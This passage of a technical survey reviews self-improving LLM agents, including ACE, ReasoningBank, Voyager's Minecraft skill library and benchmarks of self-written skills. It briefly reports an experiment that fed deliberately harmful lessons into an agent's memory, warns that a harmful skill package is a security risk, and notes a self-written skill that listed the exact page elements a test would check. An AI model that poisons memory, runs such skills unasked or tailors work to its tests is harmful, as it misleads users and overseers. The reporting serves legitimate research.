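*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, an agent that keeps its lessons as a growing list of separate entries. On two financial benchmarks, ACE answered each question and then updated its memory. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and no access to correct answers, it scored 3.4 points below the plain model on FiNER but 11 points above it on Formula. With access to correct answers, it gained 6 points on FiNER and 9 on Formula.

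Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested an agent that writes general strategies from its successes and failures, as labelled by an LLM judge. On 187 online shopping tasks, the judge's labels were right 72.7% of the time. The agent still succeeded on 49.7% of the tasks, compared with 39.0% for the same agent without memory. To find out how much the judge's accuracy mattered, they replaced its labels with the true ones and flipped some at random. The agent did about equally well with labels that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, and best when all the labels were correct.

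So one agent lost accuracy without correct labels, while the other tolerated many wrong ones. Including ACE's results with other models resolves most of this conflict. The table shows the change from the plain model, in points, when the agent was not given the correct answers. Dynamic Cheatsheet is an earlier method that rewrites its whole memory after each question.

| Model | FiNER, ACE | FiNER, Dynamic Cheatsheet | Formula, ACE | Formula, Dynamic Cheatsheet |
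|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.4 | −2.4 | +11.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.9 | −10.8 | +13.5 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | +1.7 | −3.5 | +6.0 | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.1 | −3.5 | – | – |

ACE lost accuracy in only one of seven comparisons, on FiNER, and that loss may be partly noise. On Formula, ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored two points higher without the correct answers than with them. Hiding the answers is unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few points may not mean much in these tests. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost accuracy in all seven comparisons, so the way an agent maintains its memory seems to affect how well it performs without the correct answers.

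The tasks also give the agent different amounts of evidence. In FiNER, the agent assigns one of 139 labels to an item in a financial report and sees no sign from the task itself when the label is wrong. A shopping agent sees the page change after every click, so even if the judge mislabels the attempt, the trajectory still records which menu led to the full order history. Similarly, on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code, ACE gained 14.8 points without access to the correct answers. This was close to the 17.0 it gained with them, because the code's errors and outputs already provided a lot of evidence.

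ACE can also tolerate some bad lessons. In another FiNER experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a model deliberately insert harmful ones. One harmful update in every five lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%, still well above the plain model's 70.7%. Accuracy fell below the plain model's, to 66.7%, only when every update was harmful. Less encouragingly, ACE may tolerate wrong lessons partly because the agent ignores some of them. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents often overlook or misread condensed lessons.

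### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

The ReasoningBank simulation flips verdicts at random, which spreads errors evenly across tasks. It does not test a judge that keeps making the same error on the same kind of task, as a real judge may. Two judges that are both 73% accurate can therefore have very different effects on memory. For example, if an agent always forgets to sort a list before reading off the top item, and the judge overlooks the missing step, the agent will store that mistake as a successful strategy each time.

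In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such shared errors. They had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. When GPT-5.4 regraded Haiku's answers, it tended to make errors on the same answers that Haiku had overrated, and the correlation between the stored scores and the truth rose only from 0.22 to 0.32. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

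The effect on an agent's performance was smaller. On a benchmark of database queries, an agent without memory got 52.4% right, and one that graded its own memories got 54.0% despite its grading errors. Accuracy reached 56.9% when a separate check, which also had no access to the correct answers, lowered the scores of suspect memories. Asadolahi and colleagues consider their results consistent with ReasoningBank because they think an agent can learn from its own grades as long as the answers that look right usually are right.

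An agent can learn a bad lesson even when its success or failure is judged correctly. It can succeed by luck, and *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several studies in which chance and error affected what an agent wrote to memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that a real success may come from an unsafe shortcut, or from a method that works only in that one case.

### Better evaluators without a stored answer

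An agent can also design its evaluator in advance. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 read the public rules and tool descriptions for a set of tasks and wrote one to three judges, which then stayed fixed. The judges are calls to the same model, so they could share its mistakes. To reduce that risk, the judges check the resulting state of the apps or databases as well as the agent's account of what it did.

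The program is designed to favor false fails over false passes, because a false pass delivers a wrong result to the user, while a false fail only leads to another attempt. It also keeps the first attempt unless the second passes or scores clearly higher. This guards against needless changes, which may have hurt Reflexion's performance on MBPP.

This agent outperformed the plain one on both benchmarks without being given any correct answers. It also beat ACE when ACE had no labels, but not on AppWorld when ACE could learn directly from whether its code had worked. When Asgari and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, only removing the second attempt lowered performance in all five repeats. The evaluator therefore helped most clearly by deciding when to retry, while changes to how the agent stored its lessons made no difference beyond noise.

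They also estimated how much a human expert could help by grading ten early tasks, using the benchmark's own labels as the expert's grades. The program used six of the grades to adjust how it combined the judges' scores and the other four to check that the adjustment helped. The gain was small but consistent. ACE matched the adjusted agent when given the same ten graded tasks as starting experience.

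## Skills stored as code and self-chosen tasks: Voyager

Reflexion's lessons mostly help with the task that prompted them. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that can reuse what it learns in other tasks. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, and it saves each one that works in a skill library. It can run a stored program again or call it from a larger one. It also chooses its own tasks, so nobody has to prepare a list for it.

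Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials from a large, randomly generated world made of blocks and craft them into tools. Each grade of tool lets them mine the material for the next. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond. This sequence, which players call the tech tree, makes the game a convenient test of whether an agent can build on what it has learned.

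### From a proposed task to a stored skill

GPT-4 does most of the work in three roles, each with its own prompt. It proposes tasks, writes code and judges the results. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a furnace. Its prompt gives the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, the agent's inventory and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. The task should be new but not too hard.
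2. Voyager retrieves five relevant skills from the library and adds them to the code-writing prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task.
4. The function runs in the game, producing progress messages and, if the code fails, an error report.
5. GPT-4, now acting as a critic, reads the task and the agent's new state. It decides whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change.
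6. After a failure, GPT-4 revises the function, using the messages, errors and criticism. It gets at most four rounds per task.
7. If the critic accepts the result, Voyager stores the function. If all four rounds fail, the task goes on the list of failures, and GPT-4 may propose it again later.

In the update loop, the memory M is the library plus the two lists of past tasks, the critic supplies the feedback f, and the update rule U adds a function to the library. The published pseudocode has no step that revises or deletes a stored skill.

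The critic is an LLM judge, and its task is fairly easy because it usually only has to check the inventory for an item. It still makes mistakes, and in one case failed to recognize that string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. It also receives no images of the game, because the version of GPT-4 available at the time took only text. Wang and colleagues therefore told GPT-4 not to propose building or placing tasks, whose results the critic couldn't confirm, and this restricted which skills the agent could acquire.

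### How Voyager stores, finds and combines skills

When a function passes, the cheaper model GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences. An embedding model then turns the description into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Voyager stores the code in its library under the description's vector.

For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager embeds this suggestion together with recent feedback from the game and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test with 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5%. Because the prompt includes only five skills, it stays about the same length as the library grows.

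GPT-4 can use a retrieved skill as an example when writing a new function, or the new function can call the skill directly. For instance, a stored function that mines stone first checks whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe and, if not, calls another stored function that makes one. This call needs no further reasoning from the model. Wang and colleagues expected such combinations to make the agent's abilities compound. *EvoSkill (2026)* treats Voyager's library as a forerunner of the practice of writing skills as prose instructions.

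### From wood to an iron pickaxe

The paper's sample functions and prompts show how the agent can progress to iron. It first turns a wood log into planks, sticks and a crafting table. Suppose it now has a table, six planks and four sticks, but its function for making a pickaxe has ended without making one. The critic marks the task as failed, with feedback that the agent has enough materials and should use three planks and two sticks at the table. GPT-4 revises the function, and once a pickaxe appears in the inventory, Voyager stores `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

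The next function, `mineCobblestone`, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if the agent has no pickaxe, then explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. The agent uses the cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace.

The agent can mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe. A function called `smeltFiveRawIron` makes a furnace if the agent isn't carrying one, puts it in an empty spot nearby and smelts five pieces of raw iron with coal. An iron pickaxe takes three of these ingots and two sticks.

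These functions are less general than they should be, and a successful test in one situation doesn't show that a stored skill will work in another. GPT-4 is prompted to write reusable functions that check for the items they need, yet `smeltFiveRawIron` always smelts five pieces and never checks for coal. Another sample, `craftWoodenPlanks`, fails when the agent has no log, because it fetches one but doesn't update the variable that records which kind of log the agent has. The critic presumably accepted this function when the agent already had a log, so the faulty part never ran.

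### Results in 2023

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times for up to 160 iterations, each a single round of writing or revising code. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. AutoGPT, a program that splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them in a ReAct-style loop, collected 11, 22 and 25. Reflexion collected five in each run, and ReAct between two and four.

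The next table gives the average number of iterations an agent took to make its first tool of each grade. All three runs succeeded unless the table gives a different count.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | none |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | none |
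| Reflexion | none | none | none | none |
| ReAct | none | none | none | none |

To test whether the skills transfer, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, each limited to 50 iterations. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
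| Voyager | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | none | none | none | none |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it, so the library's main benefit was speed. It cut the average number of iterations by 22% to 47%, depending on the task. The library also raised AutoGPT's successes from zero to four, which shows that skills can help an agent that didn't write them. Voyager still did much better without the library than AutoGPT did with it, so the rest of Voyager's cycle must account for most of the difference between the two agents.

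These four tasks were new, but they involved many steps Voyager already knew. All four items require iron or an iron pickaxe, and Voyager had made iron pickaxes in all three earlier runs. Recipes are the same in every Minecraft world. The experiment is good evidence that stored code helps with new combinations of familiar steps, but it doesn't test transfer to a game with different rules.

### Which parts of Voyager matter most

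Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part at a time and counted how many different items the agent collected. Replacing GPT-4's task proposals with a random choice lowered the count by 93%. The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained in other runs, so all of them were possible, but the order mattered a great deal because the agent might have to make a diamond sword before it had any wood. A fixed list of ten tasks written by people also did worse than GPT-4's proposals. That comparison is less informative, because the list led to a diamond rather than to a wide variety of items.

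Removing self-verification, the critic's check, lowered the count by 73%. Part of this drop probably comes from wasted rounds. Without a critic to end a task early, the agent used all four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of the critic's advice.

The library made little difference at first. Without it, the agent reached wooden tools one iteration later and stone tools two iterations earlier, both well within the variation between runs. But the agent without the library took eight iterations longer to reach iron tools, and its item count tended to level off in the later stages. This is consistent with skills saving work mainly on tasks with many steps. GPT-4 can write a function for chopping wood in one attempt, but making an iron tool takes many steps,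 each of which can fail.

When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing code, but not in its other two roles, the agent collected less than a fifth as many items.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The headline claim that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT comes from dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 iterations by Voyager's 6. AutoGPT's average is a poor estimate of a typical run because it comes from only three runs, with a spread of ±72. For example, runs of 50, 51 and 175 iterations would produce this average and spread, and Voyager would then be only about eight times faster than the two quicker runs.

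AutoGPT's figures also don't fit the stated limit of 160 iterations. If ± means the standard deviation, it can't exceed about 43 for three runs that average 135 iterations and all finish within 160, but the table gives 103. The list of items from AutoGPT's first run also contains no tools, although the table shows all three runs obtaining wooden, stone and iron ones. One slow run that continued past the limit would explain both discrepancies.

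The baselines also had a harder job. Wang and colleagues had to adapt them from text tasks because no language-model agent for Minecraft was available to run unmodified. They told all three only to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and none had a component that proposed suitable next tasks. AutoGPT also treated a subgoal as complete whenever its code ran without an error. Reflexion's poor result is therefore weak evidence about reflection, and mostly shows how hard it is to make progress from such a broad instruction.

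Voyager also has a lot of help controlling the game. It acts through Mineflayer, a library for Minecraft bots, and through functions the researchers wrote. One of these, `mineBlock`, finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the agent and collects them. Others craft, smelt, fight and explore. Human players and some other AI agents have to do all this from the picture on the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Voyager directly with such agents would be unfair.

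Only one of the three exploration runs produced a diamond tool, a sword. But when Wang and colleagues asked Voyager for a diamond pickaxe, it made one in all three attempts, taking 19 iterations on average. The exploration runs may therefore have produced few diamond tools partly because of the tasks GPT-4 chose.

### Reruns with newer models

Two later studies ran Voyager with other models. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) switched it to GPT-4o with minimal changes to the prompts. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) used the published code with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model.

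| Model | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (3 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) | 25 (2 of 3) | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (6 of 6) | 13 (6 of 6) | 34 (6 of 6) | 99 (2 of 6) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6 of 6) | 24 (6 of 6) | 60 (4 of 6) | 94 (1 of 6) |

In the GPT-4o runs, only pickaxes counted, and the runs stopped after 30 iterations. Otherwise, the reruns confirm that Voyager usually reaches iron but seldom diamond. None of the newer models made it clearly faster. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the prompts may suit GPT-4 best, and the two models Shi and colleagues used are relatively small.

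Shi and colleagues also question how much Voyager's skills build on one another. In the Qwen3 runs, almost none of the stored skills called other skills. GPT-4's sample skills do, so a weaker model may just make less use of the library.

Another test measured whether the agent could still do tasks it had mastered earlier. Its success rate on them fell quickly as it learned new ones, although Wang and colleagues had presented the library as a protection against forgetting. The library keeps the old code, but Voyager writes a new function each time it receives a task, drawing on five skills it retrieves from the library. Those five may become less helpful as the library grows.

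In the hardest test, reported in *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Voyager on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without the control functions that Wang and colleagues had written. The agents had only Mineflayer's basic commands and had to create their own functions for gathering and smelting. After 30 days of game time, only one of 30 Voyager agents had made a diamond tool, compared with 16 of 30 in a control group that carried no memory from one day to the next.

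The control agents took one small step at a time and saw the result, while Voyager wrote a program for a whole task, so this comparison doesn't show that a skill library makes an agent worse. Without the ready-made functions, even Voyager's fixed first task could fail repeatedly. Still, the original results clearly depended a lot on code that people had written.

The Voyager agents in this experiment also died an average of 229 times each, compared with 28 for the control agents. Voyager repeated an earlier death 88% of the time, dying from the same cause in nearly the same place. Its library stores only what worked, so it contains no warnings about places where the agent has died. Dying also carried little penalty, since the agents kept their belongings.

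### What later game-playing agents kept and dropped

Some later Minecraft agents kept the skill library but relied on people to write it. Odyssey has 183 handwritten skills, and ADAM has 47. When Shi and colleagues loaded Odyssey's skills into their own system, the agent completed all six test tasks on the first attempt in each of three runs, without any learning. Good skills can evidently make up for a lack of learning, but people have to write new ones whenever the agent needs to do something the existing skills don't cover.

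Shi and colleagues went the other way. Their agent, PSN, writes its own skills and keeps repairing them. Each skill includes a statement of what it needs and what it achieves, so the agent can plan backwards from a goal. When a task fails, a language model goes through the record of which skill called which and looks for the one at fault. Reliable skills change less often. A skill's value V is its success rate minus a term for uncertainty, which shrinks as the skill gets more use. The probability of an update is

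P(update) = 0.9 · σ(5(0.6 − V)) + 0.1,

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A new skill with V = 0 has a 96% chance of being open to repair after a failure, while a proven one with V = 1 has a 21% chance. PSN also merges overlapping skills, and it undoes the change if success on recent related tasks drops by more than 20%.

With GPT-5-mini, PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average, while Voyager did so in two of six. Without the repair step, PSN made no diamond tool in three runs but reached the iron level in all three. The repair step, like Voyager's library, therefore appears to help mainly in long tasks. PSN also uses about 3.5 times as many tokens per task as Voyager, a difference not reflected in the iteration counts.

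Smyth and Suglia kept Voyager's design but gave its agent screenshots, so it can attempt the building tasks that Wang and colleagues had excluded. The agent succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts to build five structures, which ranged from a simple pole to a pyramid. The critic reported 20 successes because it wrongly passed two pyramid attempts, each of which would become a faulty skill in a skill library.

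Like Voyager, Yuan and colleagues' agent, OpenKAGE, stores skills as code, but it has no separate component for choosing tasks. Each morning, the agent sets its own goal within a general instruction to survive, explore and build. Each night, it records the day's lessons, including what killed it, and turns successful code into skills. The prompt rules out functions with fixed places, items or quantities, so it would exclude a skill like `smeltFiveRawIron`. Three agents in separate worlds share their skills, but only a skill's author may change it. On all four models tested, 62% to 65% of skill calls used a skill that another agent had written.

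With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 24 of 30 OpenKAGE agents made a diamond tool, and four reached the Nether, a dangerous second world that none of the control agents entered. When agents didn't share their skills and lessons, only one reached the Nether. But with two of the other three models, fewer OpenKAGE agents than control agents made a diamond tool (13 against 29, and 10 against 15). All the runs used the same Minecraft world.

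Yuan and colleagues then repeated the library transfer that had helped AutoGPT, this time between models, by giving the knowledge collected by a group of DeepSeek agents to new agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash. Seven of nine agents with this knowledge found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without it. The transfer included written lessons as well as code, so the skills alone may not explain the gain.

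Robotics researchers have also adopted skill libraries, with stricter tests for what goes in. *When the World Is the Test Suite (2026)* describes ASPIRE, a system in which several coding agents repair robot programs. ASPIRE stores a repair only after a fresh agent has reproduced the success on the original task. In another system, RATs, agents propose their own practice tasks, much as Voyager does, and save working functions for other agents to use.

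## Skills written as instructions, and whether agents can write their own

Voyager's skills are JavaScript functions, which suit a game where every action is a command. Office and engineering work also depends on knowledge that is hard to put into a function, such as which statistical method an agency accepts or what to check before sending a report. Since late 2025, developers have increasingly used instructions in ordinary language as skills for this kind of work. Good instructions written by people often help agents a lot, but researchers disagree about whether agents can write useful ones themselves.

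### What a skill package contains

Anthropic introduced the format, which it calls Agent Skills, in a post that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, date to October 2025. A skill is a folder with one required file:

```
skill-name/
  SKILL.md       name, description and instructions
  scripts/       optional programs the agent can run
  references/    optional documents it can consult
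```

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe how an agent loads these files. At first it sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If one looks useful for the task, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only when it needs them. Many skills can therefore share a context window without filling it. But the agent may never open a skill that would have helped, whereas Voyager's program put five skills into every code-writing prompt.

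One skill that Li and colleagues tested helps agents use US river data to find measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without it, agents set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, Log-Pearson Type III, and gives the function calls for fitting it. With the skill, agents passed 68.5% of the time. The models could already write the code, but they didn't choose the right method without help.

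The format spread quickly, and other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Codex, also load it. In spring 2026, Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public repositories, marketplaces and partner collections. Of the roughly 767,000 they could download, 60% had a single file, and the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long. An agent may run a skill's scripts without asking the user, so a harmful skill is a security risk.

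### Expert-written and self-written skills in SkillsBench

SkillsBench measures how much skills help. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task has its own test script, so no language model judges the results. The scripts can be strict. One accepts a distance only if it is within 0.01 km of the right value. The skills may describe how to approach a class of tasks but must not contain the answer to a particular one.

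Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent program. This is close to a best case, because reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without such guidance, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The skills still lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

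Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agents wrote themselves, on three of the combinations. One session received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with instructions to write a reusable skill and not to solve the task. A new session then tried the task with only that skill. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Agent program and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Expert-written skill |
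|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Expert-written skills raised scores by 18 to 25 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8 to 12. The first version of the study, from February 2026, found an average loss of only 1.3 points from self-written skills. But it used older models and a slightly different set of tasks, and it only told the agent to write down relevant procedures before starting work. The larger loss may therefore come from splitting the work between two sessions, and it doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

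### Why the self-written skills did badly

Li and colleagues read a small sample of the runs, chosen mostly because results differed widely between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skill in the second session. The skill's content can't have caused those failures, so it is unclear why both agents lost about 11 points overall. Missing runs could explain one to three points of that loss if they counted as failures.

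In Claude Code, both sessions worked in the same environment, and writing the skills sometimes interfered with solving the task. On one task, the first session had been told not to solve the task, so it put a correct 3D file in a temporary folder. The attempt ended before the second session delivered anything.

Some skills were also wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, the agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres. The second session used this unit and reported a mass off by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so this failure is debatable. The clearest success is no better evidence, because the skill's writer had access to the environment in which the test would run and listed the exact page elements that the test would check.

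These problems make SkillsBench weak evidence about the quality of self-written instructions, but two other studies also found little benefit. When Tao and colleagues ran 83 of the tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, the pass rate was 42.9% with self-written skills and 45.5% without any. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) scored investment tasks, such as building a portfolio, from 0 to 1. The mean score, excluding one model that failed every task, was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written ones and 0.528 with expert-written ones. Writing the skills also doubled the median number of tokens used.

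The expert-written skills in FinSkillBench came with working financial programs that the agents in the other two conditions lacked. They helped most where an agent could use such a program to do the calculation. The score rose from 0.247 to 0.719 on one kind of portfolio optimization, but it didn't rise on extracting figures from company filings, which needs only simple arithmetic. Part of the experts' advantage is therefore tested code, and agents seldom include code in their own skills. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that about 99% or more of self-written skills contained only instructions, compared with 64% of those written by people.

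Zhong and colleagues nevertheless got a much better result from self-written skills. A model saw one example of a task and wrote a skill in a single pass. A fixed agent then used the skill on several versions of the task with different inputs. Accuracy rose from 10% without a skill to an average of 30% across six skill-writing models, compared with 74.5% for expert-written skills.

The different result probably comes from how these tasks were selected. It can't come from their subject matter, because most of them were modified versions of SkillsBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill, so a bad skill could not lower the success rate much. SkillsBench also includes tasks that agents often solve without a skill, and an unnecessary or mistaken skill can make them fail those.

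### What happens when agents revise their skills

An agent that writes a skill before its first attempt isn't learning from experience, because it changes its memory M without a trajectory τ or feedback f. A fairer test would let the agent try the skill, see what goes wrong and revise it over many tasks. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to May 2026 and found no benchmark that followed skills through several rounds of feedback. Two benchmarks have since come closer to doing this.

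*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 180 tasks across six kinds of work, including debugging, data processing and scheduling. The tasks form 30 families of six, and each family is based on one procedure, such as cleaning up a column of mixed date formats or numbers stored as text before sorting it. The agent practises on three tasks from each family. After an attempt, a separate model call reads a summary of it with the test results, and may write or revise a skill. The agent then attempts the other three tasks with the skills frozen. In one, the procedure is hidden inside a broader request, another contains a tempting shortcut, and the third requires several skills together.

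The next table shows the average change in success on these final tasks across ten models, compared with 34.7% for agents without skills.

| What the agent brings to the final tasks | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Condensed records of its practice attempts | +2.9 |
| Self-written skill, written before any attempt | −2.6 |
| Self-written skill, revised only after failures | −2.6 |
| Self-written skill, updated after every attempt | +0.4 |
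| Human-edited starter skill, never revised | −2.4 |
| Human-edited starter skill, revised only after failures | −0.7 |
| Human-edited starter skill, revised after every attempt | +0.8 |

Frequent revision helps only enough to cancel the harm. A gain of 0.4 points is four more successes in 900 attempts, which could easily be chance. The starter skills did worse than SkillsBench's expert-written ones partly because Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in them for the agents to fill.

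The condensed records did better than any kind of skill. They contain the same evidence the skill writer used, so turning experience into a skill seems to lose details the agent needs later. The skills were also often specific to the tasks that produced them. With skills revised after failures, Claude Opus 4.6 did 10 points better when it repeated its practice tasks but 5.6 points worse on the final tasks.

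*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences, with 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, arranged from easy to hard. After each task, the agent received feedback and could create or change skills. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, it scored higher than an agent that started every task afresh, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

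To test whether the skills caused the improvement, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields with the same history and feedback but no ability to write skills. These agents averaged 0.585, compared with 0.582 for agents with skills and 0.469 for agents that started afresh. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing earlier tasks and feedback. However, the agents with skills also kept their history, so the experiment shows only that skills added nothing to it on average, not whether a short skill could replace a long history and save a lot of space in the context window.

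### Skills that beat the experts': Skill∞

The best evidence for self-written skills comes from Skill∞, which Tao and colleagues published in October 2026. An agent improves a skill in repeated rounds:

1. It runs the current skill on practice tasks and reads the records to find out why attempts failed.
2. It writes one or two revised versions, each with a reason for the change.
3. It tests each version and sends it to a separate reviewer, which rejects versions that change nothing important or that the working agent never opened.
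4. It chooses a version to develop further, or stops. It may write at most four versions in total.

The reviewer's second rule matters because a skill that the working agent never opened can only have raised the score by chance. Ren's experiments showed how easily noisy scores can make a harmful change look helpful. The agent can also fix a skill that the working agent overlooks by rewriting the skill's description. The whole procedure is itself a skill, which Tao and colleagues first had the agent improve by practising on skills from several fields. They then compared the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-6 Luna throughout.

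| Skill | Pass rate, % |
|---|---|
| Self-written, no revision | 42.9 |
| None | 45.5 |
| Written with Anthropic's skill for writing skills | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method with two rounds of revision | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ before improving its own procedure | 55.9 |
| Expert-written | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ | 60.7 |

Revision turned a loss of about 3 points into a gain of 15. Skill∞ also beat the expert-written skills with an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and with a different agent program. But about 3 points of its 4.3-point lead in the main comparison come from just five mathematics tasks, on which Skill∞ passed 92% of attempts, compared with 40% for agents with expert-written skills. Expert-written skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The experts also wrote for agents in general, while Skill∞ tuned its skills with the same model that later used them.

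These results don't contradict SkillEvolBench, because SkillEvolBench deliberately tested agents on tasks that differed from the practice ones. Skill∞ produced a separate skill for each of the 83 tasks, so its practice was probably close to the test. It also used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, which makes sense only for work that an agent will do many times.

### When self-written skills help

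A stronger model doesn't reliably write better skills. In SkillLearnBench, the same agent reached 39% accuracy with skills written in one pass by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% with those by the larger Claude Opus 4.6. In ContinualSkillBench, though, the older and much weaker GPT-4o built up more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, apparently because it kept writing narrow new skills instead of improving the ones it had.

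The quality of the feedback seems to matter more. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise skills for office tasks over four rounds. When it relied on its own review of each attempt, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When it could question a teacher model that had read the expert-written skill, accuracy kept rising. This result covers only one model and one type of task. In the main comparison across six models, skills written with the teacher's help did slightly worse than skills written in one pass. The working agent used only 60% of the teacher-assisted skills, so some of the better advice may have gone unread. Skill∞ avoids both problems by using automatic tests and checking that agents open the skill, but the tests limit it to work that a program can grade.

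Short skills usually work better than long ones. In SkillsBench, expert-written skills of short or medium length added 19 to 21 points, while the longest added less than one, although only five tasks had skills that long. Lei and colleagues saw a similar problem when they required agents to add a file, such as a script or reference document, with every revision. Under this rule, Gemini 3 Flash built one of the largest libraries, and its success rate on the final tasks fell to 27.8%, from 35.6% without skills.

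Above all, the new task has to be close to the old ones for a self-written skill to help. In SkillLearnBench, a skill written from one example worked about as well on other versions of the same task, where only details such as the input data changed. Similarly, in ContinualSkillBench, agents with skills did better than agents with only their history on questions with one exact answer, but usually worse on open-ended ones, where a fixed procedure can get in the way. Self-written skills are therefore most promising for work that recurs in nearly the same form and that a program can check. For more varied work, the record of earlier attempts may be more useful than a skill made from it.

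## Extracting lessons that carry over to new tasks

A lesson is shorter and more general than a skill. For example, a lesson might be to sort the search results before naming the cheapest product, without the steps for any particular shop. A lesson is less useful than a skill for repeating a task exactly, but it could apply to many more tasks. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways of extracting lessons from past attempts.

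### ExpeL and its list of insights

Unlike Reflexion, the agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) carries its lessons over to other tasks. It first practises on a set of training tasks and then attempts new ones, with a single try at each:

1. The agent works through the training tasks with Reflexion, retrying after failures. The program stores every trajectory, including the failed ones.
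2. A language model compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task. It also looks for patterns in successes on different tasks. After each comparison, it can add an insight to a list, or edit, upvote or downvote an existing one.
3. For a new task, the program puts the whole list in the prompt, together with the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

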